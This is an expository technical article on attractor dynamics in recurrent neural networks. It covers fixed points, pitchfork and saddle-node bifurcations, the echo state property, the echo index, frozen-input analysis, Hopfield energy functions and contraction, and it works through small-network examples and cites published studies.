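# Attractor dynamics in recurrent neural networks and the limits of predicting their behaviour

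## What an attractor is and what it lets one predict

A recurrent neural network keeps a set of internal numbers, called its state, and at each step computes a new state from the old one and any new input. Engineers built speech recognisers and translation systems on such networks before the transformer replaced them, neuroscientists use them to model brain circuits, and the looped language models of 2025 and 2026 apply the same kind of feedback to text. The feedback lets a fixed set of weights generate behaviour over an unlimited number of steps, and that behaviour is hard to work out from the weights. Dynamical-systems theory is the branch of mathematics that studies such repeated updates. Its central concept for long-run prediction is the attractor, a set of states that nearby states approach and then stay in.

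Write h(t) for the state, the vector of numbers that the network carries from one step to the next, and x(t) for the input at step t. The network is then a rule

h(t+1) = F(h(t), x(t)),

and F is its update map. With n units the state is a point in n-dimensional space, and a run of the network traces a sequence of points, a trajectory. As long as the input stays constant, F is the same function of the state at every step. The basic definitions apply to that case, and this section keeps to it except where a passing input has to disturb the state.

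In *Position*, an argument for using dynamical-systems theory in time-series forecasting, Durstewitz, Hemmer and colleagues (2026) define an attractor as a set of states that meets three conditions. A state in the set never leaves it, every state in some open region around the set converges to it, and no smaller set within it meets the first two conditions. The basin of attraction is the largest region from which states converge to the attractor. The simplest attractor is a stable fixed point, a single state that the update map leaves unchanged and to which nearby states converge. A limit cycle is an isolated sequence of states that repeats for ever. On a chaotic attractor, the state stays within bounds but never repeats, and nearby trajectories separate exponentially fast, at a rate measured by a positive Lyapunov exponent.

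### A network with one unit

Nearly everything in this vocabulary already appears in a network with a single unit:

h(t+1) = tanh(w h(t) + b).

Here w is the weight of the unit's connection to itself, b is a bias, and tanh is an S-shaped function that squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. A constant input simply adds to b. With w = 2, b = 0 and a starting state of 0.1, the next states are 0.197, 0.375, 0.636, 0.854, 0.936, 0.954 and 0.957, after which the state levels off near 0.958. Starting at −0.1 gives the same values with negative signs, and the state ends near −0.958. A state that starts at exactly 0 stays there. These three end states are the solutions of h = tanh(2h), so the network has three fixed points. It can hold one bit of memory because the state keeps its starting sign indefinitely.

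Both 0 and 0.958 are fixed points, but the state leaves 0 and settles at 0.958 because the slope of the update map differs between them. If the state is a small distance d from a fixed point h*, its distance one step later is roughly d times the slope at h*. For this unit, the slope at a fixed point is w(1 − h*²). At 0 the slope is 2, so each step roughly doubles the deviation and the fixed point is unstable. At ±0.958 the slope is about 0.17, so each step removes about five-sixths of the deviation and both fixed points are stable.

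With more units, the Jacobian J replaces the slope. It is the matrix of derivatives of each component of the next state with respect to each component of the present one. A small deviation d from the fixed point becomes Jd after one step and J²d after two. Deviations in every direction die away exactly when all eigenvalues of J are below 1 in absolute value, that is, when the spectral radius is below 1. The fixed point is then stable. If any eigenvalue exceeds 1 in absolute value, the fixed point is unstable. For a tanh network, Rehmer and Kroll (2022), in *The effect of the forget gate on bifurcation boundaries and dynamics*, give the Jacobian as the recurrent weight matrix with row i multiplied by 1 − h*ᵢ².

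Examining weights one at a time can lead to wrong predictions about a network's behaviour. For example, two tanh units without bias might each have a self-weight of 0.9, with the first also receiving −0.6 times the second and the second receiving 0.6 times the first. Either unit alone would decay to 0. The weight matrix for the pair, however, has eigenvalues 0.9 ± 0.6i, with absolute value 1.08, so the pair spirals away from 0. It has no other fixed point, and tanh keeps it bounded, so it circles 0 indefinitely.

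The eigenvalue test is also local. A slope of 0.17 at +0.958 guarantees that states close to +0.958 return there, but it does not show whether there are other attractors, such as the one at −0.958. Finding one stable fixed point therefore does not determine how many others the network has.

### How attractors appear and vanish

Now keep b at 0 and let w vary. Zero is a fixed point for every w, and the slope there is w itself. For w between 0 and 1 it is the only fixed point, because tanh(wh) is then smaller in size than h for every h except 0. Once w exceeds 1, the curve tanh(wh) starts out above the diagonal line for small positive h. It cannot rise above 1, so it must cross the diagonal somewhere, and since it only bends downward on that side it crosses once. Symmetry supplies a matching crossing on the negative side. To locate the new fixed points near w = 1, replace tanh(wh) by the first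 two terms of its series, wh − (wh)³/3, set this equal to h and divide by h:

h² ≈ 3(w − 1)/w³.

For w below 1 this has no real solution. Above 1 it has two, which start from zero and move apart roughly as ±√(3(w − 1)), reaching ±0.17 at w = 1.01. The slope at each is about 1 − 2(w − 1), which is below 1, so both are stable, while 0 has become unstable. A bifurcation is a change in the number, kind or stability of a system's long-run states as a parameter passes a critical value. This one is called a pitchfork bifurcation because of the shape of its diagram. In *A bio-inspired bistable recurrent cell allows for long-lasting memory*, Vecoven, Ernst and Drion (2020) proved that a gated unit switches in the same way, from one stable state at feedback strengths up to 1 to two stable states above 1.

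For negative weights, the critical value is −1. Below it, the unit overshoots at every step, and at w = −2 it settles into a limit cycle of period two, alternating between 0.958 and −0.958. *Microscopic instability in recurrent neural networks* (2015) describes the same two transitions in the average activity of a whole network, which splits into two stable levels when the slope passes 1 and starts to oscillate when it passes −1.

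Chaos is impossible in this one-unit network, whatever w and b are. If w is positive, the update map is increasing, so a state that moves up once keeps moving up, and since it cannot pass 1, it has to converge. If w is negative, the same argument applies to every second state, so the network can only settle into a fixed point or a cycle of period two. But a unit that also retains a fraction of its previous activation can become chaotic through repeated period doublings, as *Bifurcation and Stability Analysis of Bistable Neuromodules* (2016) describes. A network of two units can also be chaotic. *Analysis of Saddle-Node Bifurcation in a Small Discrete Hopfield Neural Network* (Marichal, Piñeiro and colleagues, 2010) cites an earlier proof that a two-unit network with particular weights is equivalent to the logistic map, a standard example of chaos.

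The bias can erase a memory without any change in w. Keep w = 2 and solve the fixed-point equation for b, as *Adaptive Anomaly Detection in Chaotic Time Series* (2019) does for this same unit:

b = artanh(h) − 2h,

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. As h runs from −1 to 1, the right-hand side rises, falls and rises again. It turns where its derivative, 1/(1 − h²) − 2, equals zero, which is at h = ±0.707, and at those turning points b equals ∓0.533 (the exact size is √2 − ln(1 + √2)). A bias between −0.533 and 0.533 therefore gives three fixed points, and a bias outside that range gives one. As b rises towards 0.533, the lower memory climbs from −0.958 to −0.707 while the unstable fixed point sinks from 0 to −0.707. They meet and disappear, and every state now goes to the upper memory. This is a saddle-node bifurcation, also known as a fold. For any w above 1 the threshold is √(w² − w) −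 artanh √(1 − 1/w), or about 1.30 at w = 3, so a stronger self-connection protects the memory against a larger bias.

A constant nonzero input adds to the bias, so it affects the location and stability of the fixed points. An input of 0.533 is enough to delete one of the two memories. Rehmer and Kroll leave the input out of their analysis because they wrongly hold that it has no such effect.

If b rises slowly past 0.533, a state in the lower memory jumps to the upper one. When b returns to 0, the state stays in the upper memory, even though the lower one exists again. Only a bias below −0.533 would bring it down. Physicists call this hysteresis, and *Bifurcation and Stability Analysis of Bistable Neuromodules* shows it in a single neuron by ramping the bias up and down. The present weights and input are therefore not enough to determine which memory a network is in, and one also needs its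 history or its current state.

Between the two bifurcations, the unstable fixed point marks the boundary between the basins. Even on a line, distance to an attractor is a poor guide to membership of its basin. *Adaptive Anomaly Detection in Chaotic Time Series* gives a simpler rule, that the state goes to whichever attractor is closest to the starting value. This rule works when b = 0 because of the symmetry, but fails when b = 0.3. The attractors are then at −0.908 and 0.978 and the boundary is at about −0.31, so a state that starts at −0.2 ends at the upper attractor even though it starts much closer to the lower one.

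At exactly b = 0.533, whether the state −0.707 counts as an attractor depends on the definition. All states below it converge to it, while those just above it move away. The definition used by Durstewitz and colleagues excludes it because no open region around it converges to it. *On the Concept of Attractor* (Milnor, 1985) found no agreement on the most useful definition and proposed one that includes it. Under Milnor's definition, the set of starting points that converge to an attractor must have positive size, so that a randomly chosen start might end up there, and no smaller closed set may attract the same starting points. The difference matters little for a network well away from a bifurcation, and this reference uses the stricter definition, that of Durstewitz and colleagues.

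The same mechanisms operate in larger networks, where they can combine in more ways. *Memorisation and forgetting in a learning Hopfield neural network* (2025) studies a type of network that stores patterns as attractors. With three units, the network has only one kind of bifurcation, the pitchfork at zero, which happens on a surface in the three-dimensional space of weights. Zero is stable on one side of this surface, and two memories exist on the other. In the study's main example, a network of 81 units and 3,240 weights, individual memories also form and vanish through bifurcations as the network learns. Rehmer and Kroll examined about 24 million settings of a two-unit tanh network, with every weight and bias between −1.6 and 1.6. About 40 per cent fell outside the region with a single stable resting state, so one cannot assume that even a two-unit network just settles down. Durstewitz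 and colleagues call multistability, the existence of several attractors under the same input, the rule in high-dimensional systems such as the brain and the climate.

### Where, when, and what on the way

Knowing a recurrent network's attractors and their basins lets one predict where the network ends up, but not when it gets there or what it outputs in the meantime. *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks* (Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio, 2012) says that attractors describe asymptotic behaviour, which is what happens as the number of steps grows without bound. It adds that in practice an input can leave the state near one attractor or push it out of the basin altogether.

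In the one-unit network, whether an input flips the memory depends on both its size and its duration. Suppose w = 2, b = 0 and the state is at rest at −0.958. A pulse that lasts one step must exceed 1.915 to flip the memory, but an input of 0.6 is enough if it lasts at least 12 steps. If that input is removed after 11 steps, the state is at −0.146, which is still negative, so it returns to −0.958.

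The delay is as long as 12 steps because the input of 0.6 is only just past the threshold of 0.533. The lower memory no longer exists under that input, but the update map still changes the state very little near where it used to be. The delay grows as the input gets closer to the threshold, to roughly 40 steps at 0.54 and about 370 when the input exceeds the threshold by 0.0001. Nakahara and Doya (1998), in *Near Saddle-Node Bifurcation Behavior as Dynamics in Working Memory for Goal-Directed Behavior*, proposed this lingering as a mechanism of working memory and found it in networks that an evolutionary search had optimised for a memory task. An observer who watched such a network for 100 steps could easily mistake the lingering state for an attractor.

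The list of attractors therefore gives little information about how long the state takes to reach one. The slope or the Jacobian at the attractor gives the speed of the final approach, but the time before that depends on where the state starts. With w = 2 and b = 0, a state that starts at 0.000001 takes 17 steps to pass 0.1. At the pitchfork, w = 1, the state approaches 0 slowly, roughly as √(3/(2t)), and is still near 0.04 after a thousand steps.

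The gated unit of Vecoven and colleagues separates where from when very cleanly. Without input its update is

h(t+1) = c h(t) + (1 − c) tanh(a h(t)),

with c between 0 and 1. Set h(t+1) equal to h(t) and c drops out, so the fixed points depend on a alone. The speed does depend on c. Hold a at 2, as in the running example. With c = 0 the distance to the attractor shrinks tenfold in one or two steps, and with c = 0.9 that takes about 26.

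This affects outputs too. Suppose a readout gives "yes" if the state is above 0.5 after five steps from a start at 0.1, and "no" otherwise. The state reaches 0.936 with c = 0, giving "yes", but only 0.158 with c = 0.9, giving "no". The two networks have the same attractors and basins but give opposite outputs. In networks with several units, a deviation can grow for a while before it dies out, even when every eigenvalue is below 1, because one unit may pass a magnified copy of it to another.

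Durstewitz and colleagues warn that a transient, the part of a trajectory before it settles, is in turn not informative about the shape of the attractor. To study the attractor, researchers commonly simulate at least 1,000 steps, often 10,000 or more, and discard the beginning. A network that always answers within a few dozen steps may give all its answers during the transient, so its attractors are at best indirect evidence about what it will output.

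Complete answers to all three questions would still not determine what the state means, because that depends on the inputs and the readout. In the one-unit network with b = 0, flipping the sign of every state in a trajectory gives another valid trajectory, so the dynamics don't distinguish the memory at 0.958 from the one at −0.958. Readout weights of 1 and −1 turn the same state into opposite outputs. The positive memory could record that a door is open or that a sentence contains a negation, depending on which inputs push the state there, and an analysis of fixed points cannot identify those inputs.

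A page of algebra is enough to work out how a single unit behaves for every weight, bias and starting state. Trained networks have thousands of units or more, their inputs change while they run, and nobody can solve their fixed-point equations by hand. The practical question is when someone who has the weights can predict what the network will do.

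## Defining the system when inputs keep changing

Before predicting anything from the weights, an analyst has to decide which numbers count as the state, which input sequences to allow and how many steps the prediction must cover. These choices matter because the same network can have a single stable behaviour under one input and several under another.

The textbook definition of an attractor assumes a constant update map. A working network receives a new word, sensor reading or video frame at every step, so its map at step t is F_t(h) = F(h, x(t)). A fixed point of one of these maps is usually not a fixed point of the next, and the state may never come to rest. Theorists often avoid this problem by assuming zero input. In *Interpreting multi-stable behaviour in input-driven recurrent neural networks*, Ceni (2021) calls that assumption quite unrealistic for demanding tasks. In an input-driven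 network, the counterpart of an attractor is a stable response, a sequence of states that nearby trajectories approach when they receive the same input.

### Forgetting the starting state

A network has the echo state property under a given input sequence if two copies that start in different states and receive the same inputs converge to the same trajectory. The term comes from work on echo state networks, whose designers leave the recurrent weights random and train only the readout. The readout needs a state that depends on the inputs rather than on where the network started.

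Two copies of the one-unit network h(t+1) = tanh(wh(t) + u(t)), where u is the input, converge from any starting states under the same input sequence if w lies between −1 and 1. The slope of the map never exceeds |w| in magnitude, so at w = 0.5 each step at least halves the distance between the copies. At w = 0.99 they still converge, but without input a small difference near zero takes about 229 steps to shrink tenfold, so anyone predicting the next 50 steps would still need to know the starting state.

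For a single unit, |w| is the spectral radius of the weight matrix. Designers of larger networks adopted the same rule and scaled their random matrices to a spectral radius below 1. Yildiz, Jaeger and Kiebel (2012), in *Re-Visiting the Echo State Property*, gave analytical examples in which this is not enough. A simple case with two units shows one way it can go wrong:

h₁(t+1) = tanh(2h₁ − 2h₂ + u₁)

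h₂(t+1) = tanh(2h₁ − 2h₂ + u₂).

Both eigenvalues of the weight matrix are 0. Without input, the units have equal values after one step and are exactly 0 after two, so the network retains nothing of its initial state. If u₁ is instead held at 2 and u₂ at 10, the second unit receives a total of at least 6 and stays within 0.00002 of 1. Its effect on the first unit, −2, cancels u₁, leaving very nearly h₁(t+1) = tanh(2h₁). This has two stable states, at ±0.958, so the network can store a bit indefinitely even though its spectral radius is zero.

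The rule fails because the weight matrix equals the Jacobian only where every unit is at zero with no net input. Elsewhere, each row of the weight matrix is shrunk by its own factor, and shrinking some rows more than others can raise the spectral radius. In this example, the second unit saturates and barely responds to its input, so it no longer cancels the first unit's self-excitation.

*The spectral radius remains a valid indicator of the echo state property* defends the rule with experiments on large random networks. Those experiments used zero input and zero bias, the same conditions under which the two-unit network forgets everything. The rule is therefore a reasonable heuristic for large random networks under those conditions, but it guarantees nothing about a trained network under changing input. Contraction, in which every update brings any two states closer by at least a fixed factor,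 does guarantee forgetting.

It also matters whether a claim covers one input sequence or all sequences within a range. Ceni, Ashwin and colleagues (2020), in *The Echo Index and multistability in input-driven recurrent neural networks*, work with a formal definition under which the property holds for an input sequence if exactly one trajectory extends from the infinite past to the infinite future. If this is true for every sequence with values in a closed, bounded set, all starting states do converge to that trajectory. For a single sequence they may not. The paper's counterexample is

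h(t+1) = tanh(u(t) h(t)/(1 + |h(t)|)),

with u = 1/1.5 at all negative times and u = 1.5 from time 0 onwards. Only h = 0 has an infinite past, so the definition is met. But from time 0 onwards every other state moves away from zero and settles near 0.41 or −0.41. Even specialists have slipped on these definitions: Jaeger (2020), in *Erratum note for the techreport, The “echo state” approach*, corrected a condition that his 2001 report had wrongly listed as equivalent to the others.

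### Counting stable responses

Some tasks require a network's response to depend on its starting state. Ceni and colleagues give the example of a network that starts with an integer and adds a stream of integers to it modulo N. The correct running total depends on the first integer, so the network needs N different responses to the same stream.

Their echo index counts such responses. A network has echo index n under an input sequence if it has n stable responses that stay a minimum distance apart and together attract all starting states, except for a set of zero volume along the basin boundaries. Convergence must also be uniform in time, which excludes the counterexample above. The index is undefined if the network has a chaotic response or a continuum of responses.

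With w = 2, the one-unit network has echo index 2 under zero input and 1 under a constant input of 0.6. A statement such as "the network has two attractors" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the input.

Ceni and colleagues prove that if a constant input gives a fixed point that attracts all nearby states at a definite rate, any input sequence that stays close enough to that constant gives a stable response near the fixed point. The theorem gives no general bound for "close enough", but the bound can be calculated exactly for the one-unit network. If h is at most −0.707 and u is at most 0.533, the next state is at most tanh(−1.414 + 0.533), which is −0.707. A negative memory therefore persists under any sequence of inputs below 0.533, and by symmetry the positive memory persists under any sequence above −0.533.

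The paper also proves that inputs of large amplitude have the opposite effect and force a single response, because tanh is almost flat far from zero and removes the differences between states. This doesn't happen in the two-unit example because only one of its units saturates.

### Freezing the input

A common shortcut is to hold the input at one of its values, find the attractors of the resulting time-invariant map, and repeat this for other values. This reduces a hard problem to many standard ones. Whether the results describe the network in operation depends on how fast the input changes compared with how fast the state settles.

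In the pulse example from the one-unit network, with w = 2 and a constant input of 0.6, the frozen map has a single attractor at 0.989, so a frozen analysis predicts that the pulse will flip a negative memory. Starting from −0.958, the states are −0.866, −0.811, −0.771, −0.736, −0.703, −0.667, −0.625, −0.572, −0.496, −0.373, −0.146 and 0.299. The sign changes only at step 12, so any shorter pulse fails to flip the memory, contrary to the prediction.

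The length of this slow passage near the vanished fixed point follows from the update map. The state moves by tanh(2h + u) − h in one step, and this movement is smallest where the slope of the map equals 1. There it comes to exactly half the amount by which the input exceeds the threshold of 0.533. At an input of 0.6 the smallest movement is about 0.034, near h = −0.741. Call the excess over the threshold ε and the distance from this slowest point s. The movement per step is then about ε/2 + √2 s², and adding up the steps needed to cross the region gives a passage time of roughly

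π/√(ε/√2) ≈ 3.7/√ε.

Cutting the excess to a quarter therefore doubles the delay. At an input of 0.6, the formula gives 14 steps instead of the true 12, because it is accurate only for small excesses.

Freezing can also give the wrong answer for an input that never stops. Suppose the input alternates between 0.6 and 0. A network that starts at −0.958 stays negative for ever, eventually alternating between −0.855 and −0.937, even though the frozen map at 0.6, which the network applies at every second step, has no negative attractor. Each step with input raises the state, and the next step without input lowers it again.

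The opposite error is also possible, because the driven system can be unstable even when every frozen map is stable. Suppose one linear map sends (x, y) to (0.5x + 2y, 0.5y) and another sends (x, y) to (0.5x, 2x + 0.5y). Each has a spectral radius of 0.5, so repeating either one brings every state towards zero. Alternating them multiplies a typical state by about 4.5 every two steps, because each map amplifies the coordinate that the other makes large.

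The shortcut is safe if the fixed points move slowly and every frozen map multiplies the distance to its own fixed point by at most r, where r < 1 and both r and the measure of distance are the same for all the maps. If the state is at distance e from the current fixed point, one update reduces this to at most re, and the fixed point's move before the next step adds at most some amount v. Over many steps the distance settles to at most v/(1 − r), so a frozen analysis locates the state to within that margin, provided the state stays where the factor r applies.

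### Switching between memories

Freezing the input works best when a network receives brief pulses separated by silence, because the same map then applies for most of the run. In *Interpreting Recurrent Neural Networks Behaviour via Excitable Network Attractors*, Ceni, Ashwin and Livi (2019) studied echo state networks of 500 units on such a task. Each of the network's two outputs must hold the sign of the last pulse on its channel, and a pulse arrives on about one step in ten. The trained readout feeds back into the network, so training changes the effective recurrent weights.

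When the input is zero, the network needs four stable fixed points, one for each combination of signs. But once both channels have received a pulse, an ideal solution gives the same output whatever its starting state. Whether the starting state affects the output therefore depends on the input.

The method searches for the fixed points of the zero-input map and records how pulses displace the state near each stable one. It then places a grid of starting states along the few directions in which the pulses move the state, and runs each without input to see where it ends. The result is a directed graph called an excitable network attractor, whose nodes are stable fixed points and whose arrows are possible switches between them. Each arrow has a threshold, which is the smallest distance from the fixed point at which a starting state on the grid lies in the other basin.

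In one trained network with a low average error, on the order of 0.001, this graph contained two surplus fixed points. One produced the output (−0.84, −0.40) where (−1, −1) was correct, and a switch to it explained a visible error around step 13,200. The average error alone could not have revealed this cause. Ceni, Ashwin and Livi also compared two networks with similarly low training errors. The network whose graph had unwanted arrows and unbalanced switching strengths broke down at a noise level of 0.08, while the other broke down at 0.14. This is one hand-picked pair, so it illustrates a possible use of the graph but does not establish how well the graph predicts robustness.

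The fixed points lay almost exactly in a plane, but the pulses switched the state between them by pushing it out of that plane. An analyst who kept only the two directions with the most variance would have discarded the switching mechanism.

### A fixed point that moves at every step

The Continuous Thought Machine, a recurrent image classifier from 2025, processes one image for 50 steps, called ticks. The image stays the same throughout, so any change in the update map comes from inside the model. At each tick, the model updates the activations of its units and a memory of which units have been active together, and it reads its answer from that memory. The update map is constant if the state includes the activations, the memory, the recent history of the units and a tick count. If the state includes only the activations, the rest acts as a changing input.

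Hannagan (2026), in *Riding the Fixed-Point Curve*, made the second choice and analysed the published 4,096-unit ImageNet model. He froze the memory and history at a given tick and iterated the resulting map, which converged for 3,055 of 3,072 combinations of image and tick. The Jacobians at these fixed points had a median spectral radius of 0.15 and a maximum of 0.95. A further 3,456 runs from other starting states all reached these same fixed points, so he found no sign of a second basin.

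The model never reaches these fixed points, because each tick changes the memory and moves the fixed point. On average, the activations were at a distance of 41.4 from the current fixed point and 5.9 from the previous one, so they trail the moving fixed point by one tick. One update multiplied the distance to the fixed point by a median factor of 0.11, and the fixed point moved by a median of 37 per tick. With r = 0.11 and v = 37, the bound above gives similar distances, about 42 from the current fixed point and 5 from the previous one. This is only a consistency check, since it puts medians into a formula for worst cases. The frozen maps can also stretch some deviations, by a median factor of 3.2 in the worst direction, so their small spectral radii alone would not rule out the instability of the alternating linear maps.

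The small spectral radius is also not an achievement of training. An untrained model had a median of 0.05.

Knowing the fixed point at each tick is also not enough to predict the model's answer. When Hannagan held the activations constant after tick 10 and let the memory continue to accumulate them, accuracy at the last tick fell from 0.73 to 0.02–0.03. Accuracy was still 0.72 when the memory received the original activations in random order. The answer depends on the range of states the activations pass through, which an analysis of activations with frozen memory leaves out. These results come from one trained model and one task.

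### When outputs shape the inputs

A network that controls a robot or plays a game influences its own future inputs, so its properties under a given input sequence may not carry over to the combined system. For example, a one-unit network with w = 0.5 forgets its starting state under every input sequence. If it is connected to an environment that returns 1.5 times the state as the next input, the combined rule is h(t+1) = tanh(2h(t)), which has two stable memories. In this case, the state has to include the environment for these memories to appear in the analysis.

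In *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) treat the network and its environment as one system. They trained three types of recurrent network on mazes and video games, using two training methods. They had each network attempt the same level repeatedly, resetting its position after each attempt but preserving its internal state. Once a network had adapted to a level, its internal state settled into a closed loop that repeated with each attempt. The team also ran pairs of slightly different copies for 1,000 steps. The copies converged on average in trained networks but separated in randomly initialised ones.

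Li and colleagues prove that such a loop exists under two assumptions. First, the input repeats exactly with some period T. Second, the network is in a region of states that it cannot leave under any allowed input, and each update there multiplies the distance between any two states by at most λ, where λ < 1. One full period then multiplies distances by at most λ^T, so the region contains exactly one periodic trajectory, and all others there converge to it.

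Neither assumption follows from the weights. The observations repeat only if the network's actions repeat, which the proof assumes. The evidence for the shrinking region is a set of eigenvalues at 50 points along the loop of one maze-solving network. That calculation ignores the inputs and treats the network as running in continuous time, which can make an unstable point look stable. For the one-unit network with w = −2, it gives an eigenvalue of −3 at zero, which indicates stability, but the actual update doubles every small deviation there.

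In a further experiment, Li and colleagues recorded the observations from one successful loop, replayed them to the network from 100,000 random starting states for 1,000 steps, and kept the runs that had become periodic. Different starting states led to many different stable loops under the same recorded input, so uniqueness holds at most within a limited region. Most of these loops produced the wrong actions. The researchers call them "ghost orbits" because in a live environment the wrong actions would lead to different observations and break the loop.

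The loops were also less robust in *Bossfight* and *Bigfish*, two games with moving opponents or prey. Disturbing the internal state in these games led to long excursions, and for some levels the state only partly settled again. The study covers only tasks that restart repeatedly and leaves open whether networks in continuous tasks settle into loops, fixed points or chaos.

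## Proving convergence from the weights

For some networks, we can prove how every run ends from the weights, without simulating the network or searching for fixed points. These proofs work only for networks with special structure. Symmetric connections rule out all long-run behaviour except rest and alternation between two states, weak connections make all runs converge towards each other (contraction), and in one family of model circuits the wiring diagram determines many of the fixed points. The input is constant throughout this section, except where contraction makes that assumption unnecessary.

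### Energy functions

In 1982 the physicist John Hopfield described a memory network whose units are either on (+1) or off (−1). Unit i receives the total input

aᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ sⱼ + bᵢ,

where sⱼ is the state of unit j, wᵢⱼ is the weight from unit j to unit i, and bᵢ is a bias. When unit i updates, it takes the sign of aᵢ, or keeps its state if aᵢ is zero. Hopfield required symmetric weights (wᵢⱼ = wⱼᵢ), no self-connections, and updates of one unit at a time. Under these conditions the energy

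E = −½ Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ − Σᵢ bᵢ sᵢ

never rises. To see why, collect the terms that contain sᵢ. Each pair of units appears twice in the double sum, once with wᵢⱼ and once with wⱼᵢ. Symmetry makes the two terms equal, so the factor ½ leaves one of them, and everything that contains sᵢ adds up to −sᵢaᵢ. If unit i flips while the others stay put, aᵢ does not change, and the new sᵢ has the same sign as aᵢ. The energy therefore falls by exactly 2|aᵢ|.

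Each flip lowers the energy, so the network can never return to a state it has left. Because it has only 2ⁿ states, the flips must eventually stop, and as long as the network keeps updating every unit, they stop at a fixed point.

A network with three units is small enough to work out completely. Let w₁₂ = 3, w₁₃ = −1 and w₂₃ = 2, with no biases, so that E = −3s₁s₂ + s₁s₃ − 2s₂s₃. Reversing all three signs changes neither the energy nor the logic, so four of the eight states are enough:

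| State | Energy | Inputs a₁, a₂, a₃ | Next state if all units update together |
|---|---|---|---|
| + + + | −4 | 2, 5, 1 | + + + |
| + + − | −2 | 4, 1, 1 | + + + |
| − + + | 0 | 2, −1, 3 | + − + |
| + − + | 6 | −4, 5, −3 | − + − |

The only fixed points are + + + and its mirror image − − −. When units update one at a time, every other state reaches one of them in at most three flips, but which one it reaches can depend on the order of the updates. In the state − + +, units 1 and 2 both have the opposite sign to their inputs. If unit 1 updates first, the network reaches + + +. If unit 2 updates first, the network moves to − − + and then to − − −. The energy argument therefore proves that the network settles, but it can't always predict which fixed point the network will reach from a given starting state.

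The proof fails when units update simultaneously, because each unit responds to the other units' old states while those units are also changing. For example, the network moves from − + + to + − +, and the energy rises from 0 to 6. It then alternates forever between + − + and − + −, both of which have the highest possible energy. Half of the eight states lead to this cycle.

With symmetric weights nothing longer than a cycle of two is possible, provided no input is exactly zero. The proof uses a quantity that involves two successive states:

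L(t) = −Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ sᵢ(t+1) sⱼ(t) − Σᵢ bᵢ [sᵢ(t+1) + sᵢ(t)].

Because the weights are symmetric, L(t) − L(t−1) = −Σᵢ aᵢ(t) [sᵢ(t+1) − sᵢ(t−1)]. Each sᵢ(t+1) has the sign of aᵢ(t), so L falls unless the state at t+1 is the same as the state at t−1. In the example, L falls from −6 to −12 as the network enters the cycle, and it is −8 at the two fixed points.

A similar argument covers the tanh networks of the earlier sections, whose units all update together. Let W be a symmetric weight matrix, and define

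E(h) = −½ hᵀWh − bᵀh + Σᵢ G(hᵢ),

where G is the function with G(0) = 0 and slope artanh(h). One update moves the state by some vector Δ. The inputs Wh + b are equal to artanh of the new state, and the second derivative of G, 1/(1 − h²), is at least 1. Putting these two facts into the difference between the new and the old energy gives

E(new) − E(old) ≤ −½ Δᵀ(W + I)Δ.

The energy therefore falls at every step that moves the state, if all eigenvalues of W are greater than −1. The steps shrink to zero, and if the fixed points are isolated, the state converges to one of them. For a single unit the condition is w > −1, which matches the fact that the unit starts to alternate when w falls below −1. The condition puts no upper limit on the eigenvalues, so the network can have many memories.

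Hopfield extended the energy argument in 1984 to units with graded responses that change continuously in time. Michael Cohen and Stephen Grossberg had published a more general theorem a year earlier, for systems of the form

dxᵢ/dt = rᵢ(xᵢ) [fᵢ(xᵢ) − Σⱼ cᵢⱼ gⱼ(xⱼ)],

where the coefficients cᵢⱼ are symmetric, every rᵢ is positive and every gⱼ is increasing. Their energy function is

V = ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ cᵢⱼ gᵢ(xᵢ) gⱼ(xⱼ) − Σᵢ ∫ fᵢ(x) gᵢ′(x) dx,

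and differentiating it along a trajectory gives

dV/dt = −Σᵢ rᵢ(xᵢ) gᵢ′(xᵢ) [fᵢ(xᵢ) − Σⱼ cᵢⱼ gⱼ(xⱼ)]².

No term on the right can be positive. If the trajectory stays bounded and every gᵢ has a positive slope everywhere, the state approaches the set of fixed points. Hopfield's graded network is the special case with rᵢ = 1, fᵢ(x) = bᵢ − x and cᵢⱼ = −wᵢⱼ. The theorem also covers some models of competing biological populations.

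All of these proofs depend on the weights being symmetric. Without symmetry, even two on-off units may never settle. If the first always takes the opposite of the second's state (a weight of −1) and the second copies the first (a weight of 1), then updating them in turn takes them through + +, − +, − − and + − and back to + +. The tanh pair in the first section, with cross-weights of −0.6 and 0.6, circles zero for a similar reason. An analyst can check a weight matrix for symmetry in seconds, but ordinary gradient training does not keep it symmetric unless the designer ties the weights. The energy function also doesn't show how many memories a network has, and estimating how many random patterns a large network can store takes statistical methods.

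### Contraction

A different condition works without symmetry and guarantees a single destination. Consider the update h(t+1) = φ(Wh(t) + Ux(t)), where φ acts on each unit separately and has a slope of at most L. For tanh, L is 1. The spectral norm of W, written ‖W‖, is the largest factor by which W can stretch any vector. If two copies of the network are in states h and h′ and receive the same input, then after one step

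distance ≤ L ‖W(h − h′)‖ ≤ L‖W‖ · ‖h − h′‖.

If the factor c = L‖W‖ is below 1, each update shrinks the distance between the copies to at most c times its previous value. Miller and Hardt (2018) use this condition in *Stable Recurrent Models* to define stability for plain recurrent networks.

Under constant input, contraction implies that the network has exactly one fixed point. Each change in the state is at most c times as large as the previous one, so the total length of all future steps is finite and the state converges. There cannot be two fixed points, because an update would leave both in place, while contraction requires it to bring them closer together. After t steps, the distance to the fixed point is at most cᵗ times the initial distance. With c = 0.9, this distance falls at least a millionfold in about 131 steps. With c = 0.99, the same reduction can take about 1,375 steps.

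The same geometric series gives a practical stopping rule. If the last step had length s, the remaining distance to the fixed point is at most s·c/(1 − c), which is 9s for c = 0.9. Without contraction, a short step does not guarantee that a fixed point is near. The one-unit network, for example, takes many short steps through the region where a fixed point has vanished.

This argument also applies when the input changes over time, because the bound on the distance holds for every x(t). A contracting network has exactly one stable response to each input sequence, so an analyst can count the responses without specifying which inputs are allowed.

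A spectral radius below 1 is a weaker condition than a spectral norm below 1. The matrix with rows (0.5, 2) and (0, 0.5), one of the two alternating linear maps in the previous section, has both eigenvalues equal to 0.5 but a spectral norm of 2.118. It sends the vector (0, 1) to (2, 0.5), which is about twice as long. Repeating this linear map still brings every state towards zero, but a tanh network can retain a bit even with a spectral radius of 0, as the two-unit example in the previous section did. That network's weight matrix has a spectral norm of 4, so the norm test correctly gives no guarantee of convergence.

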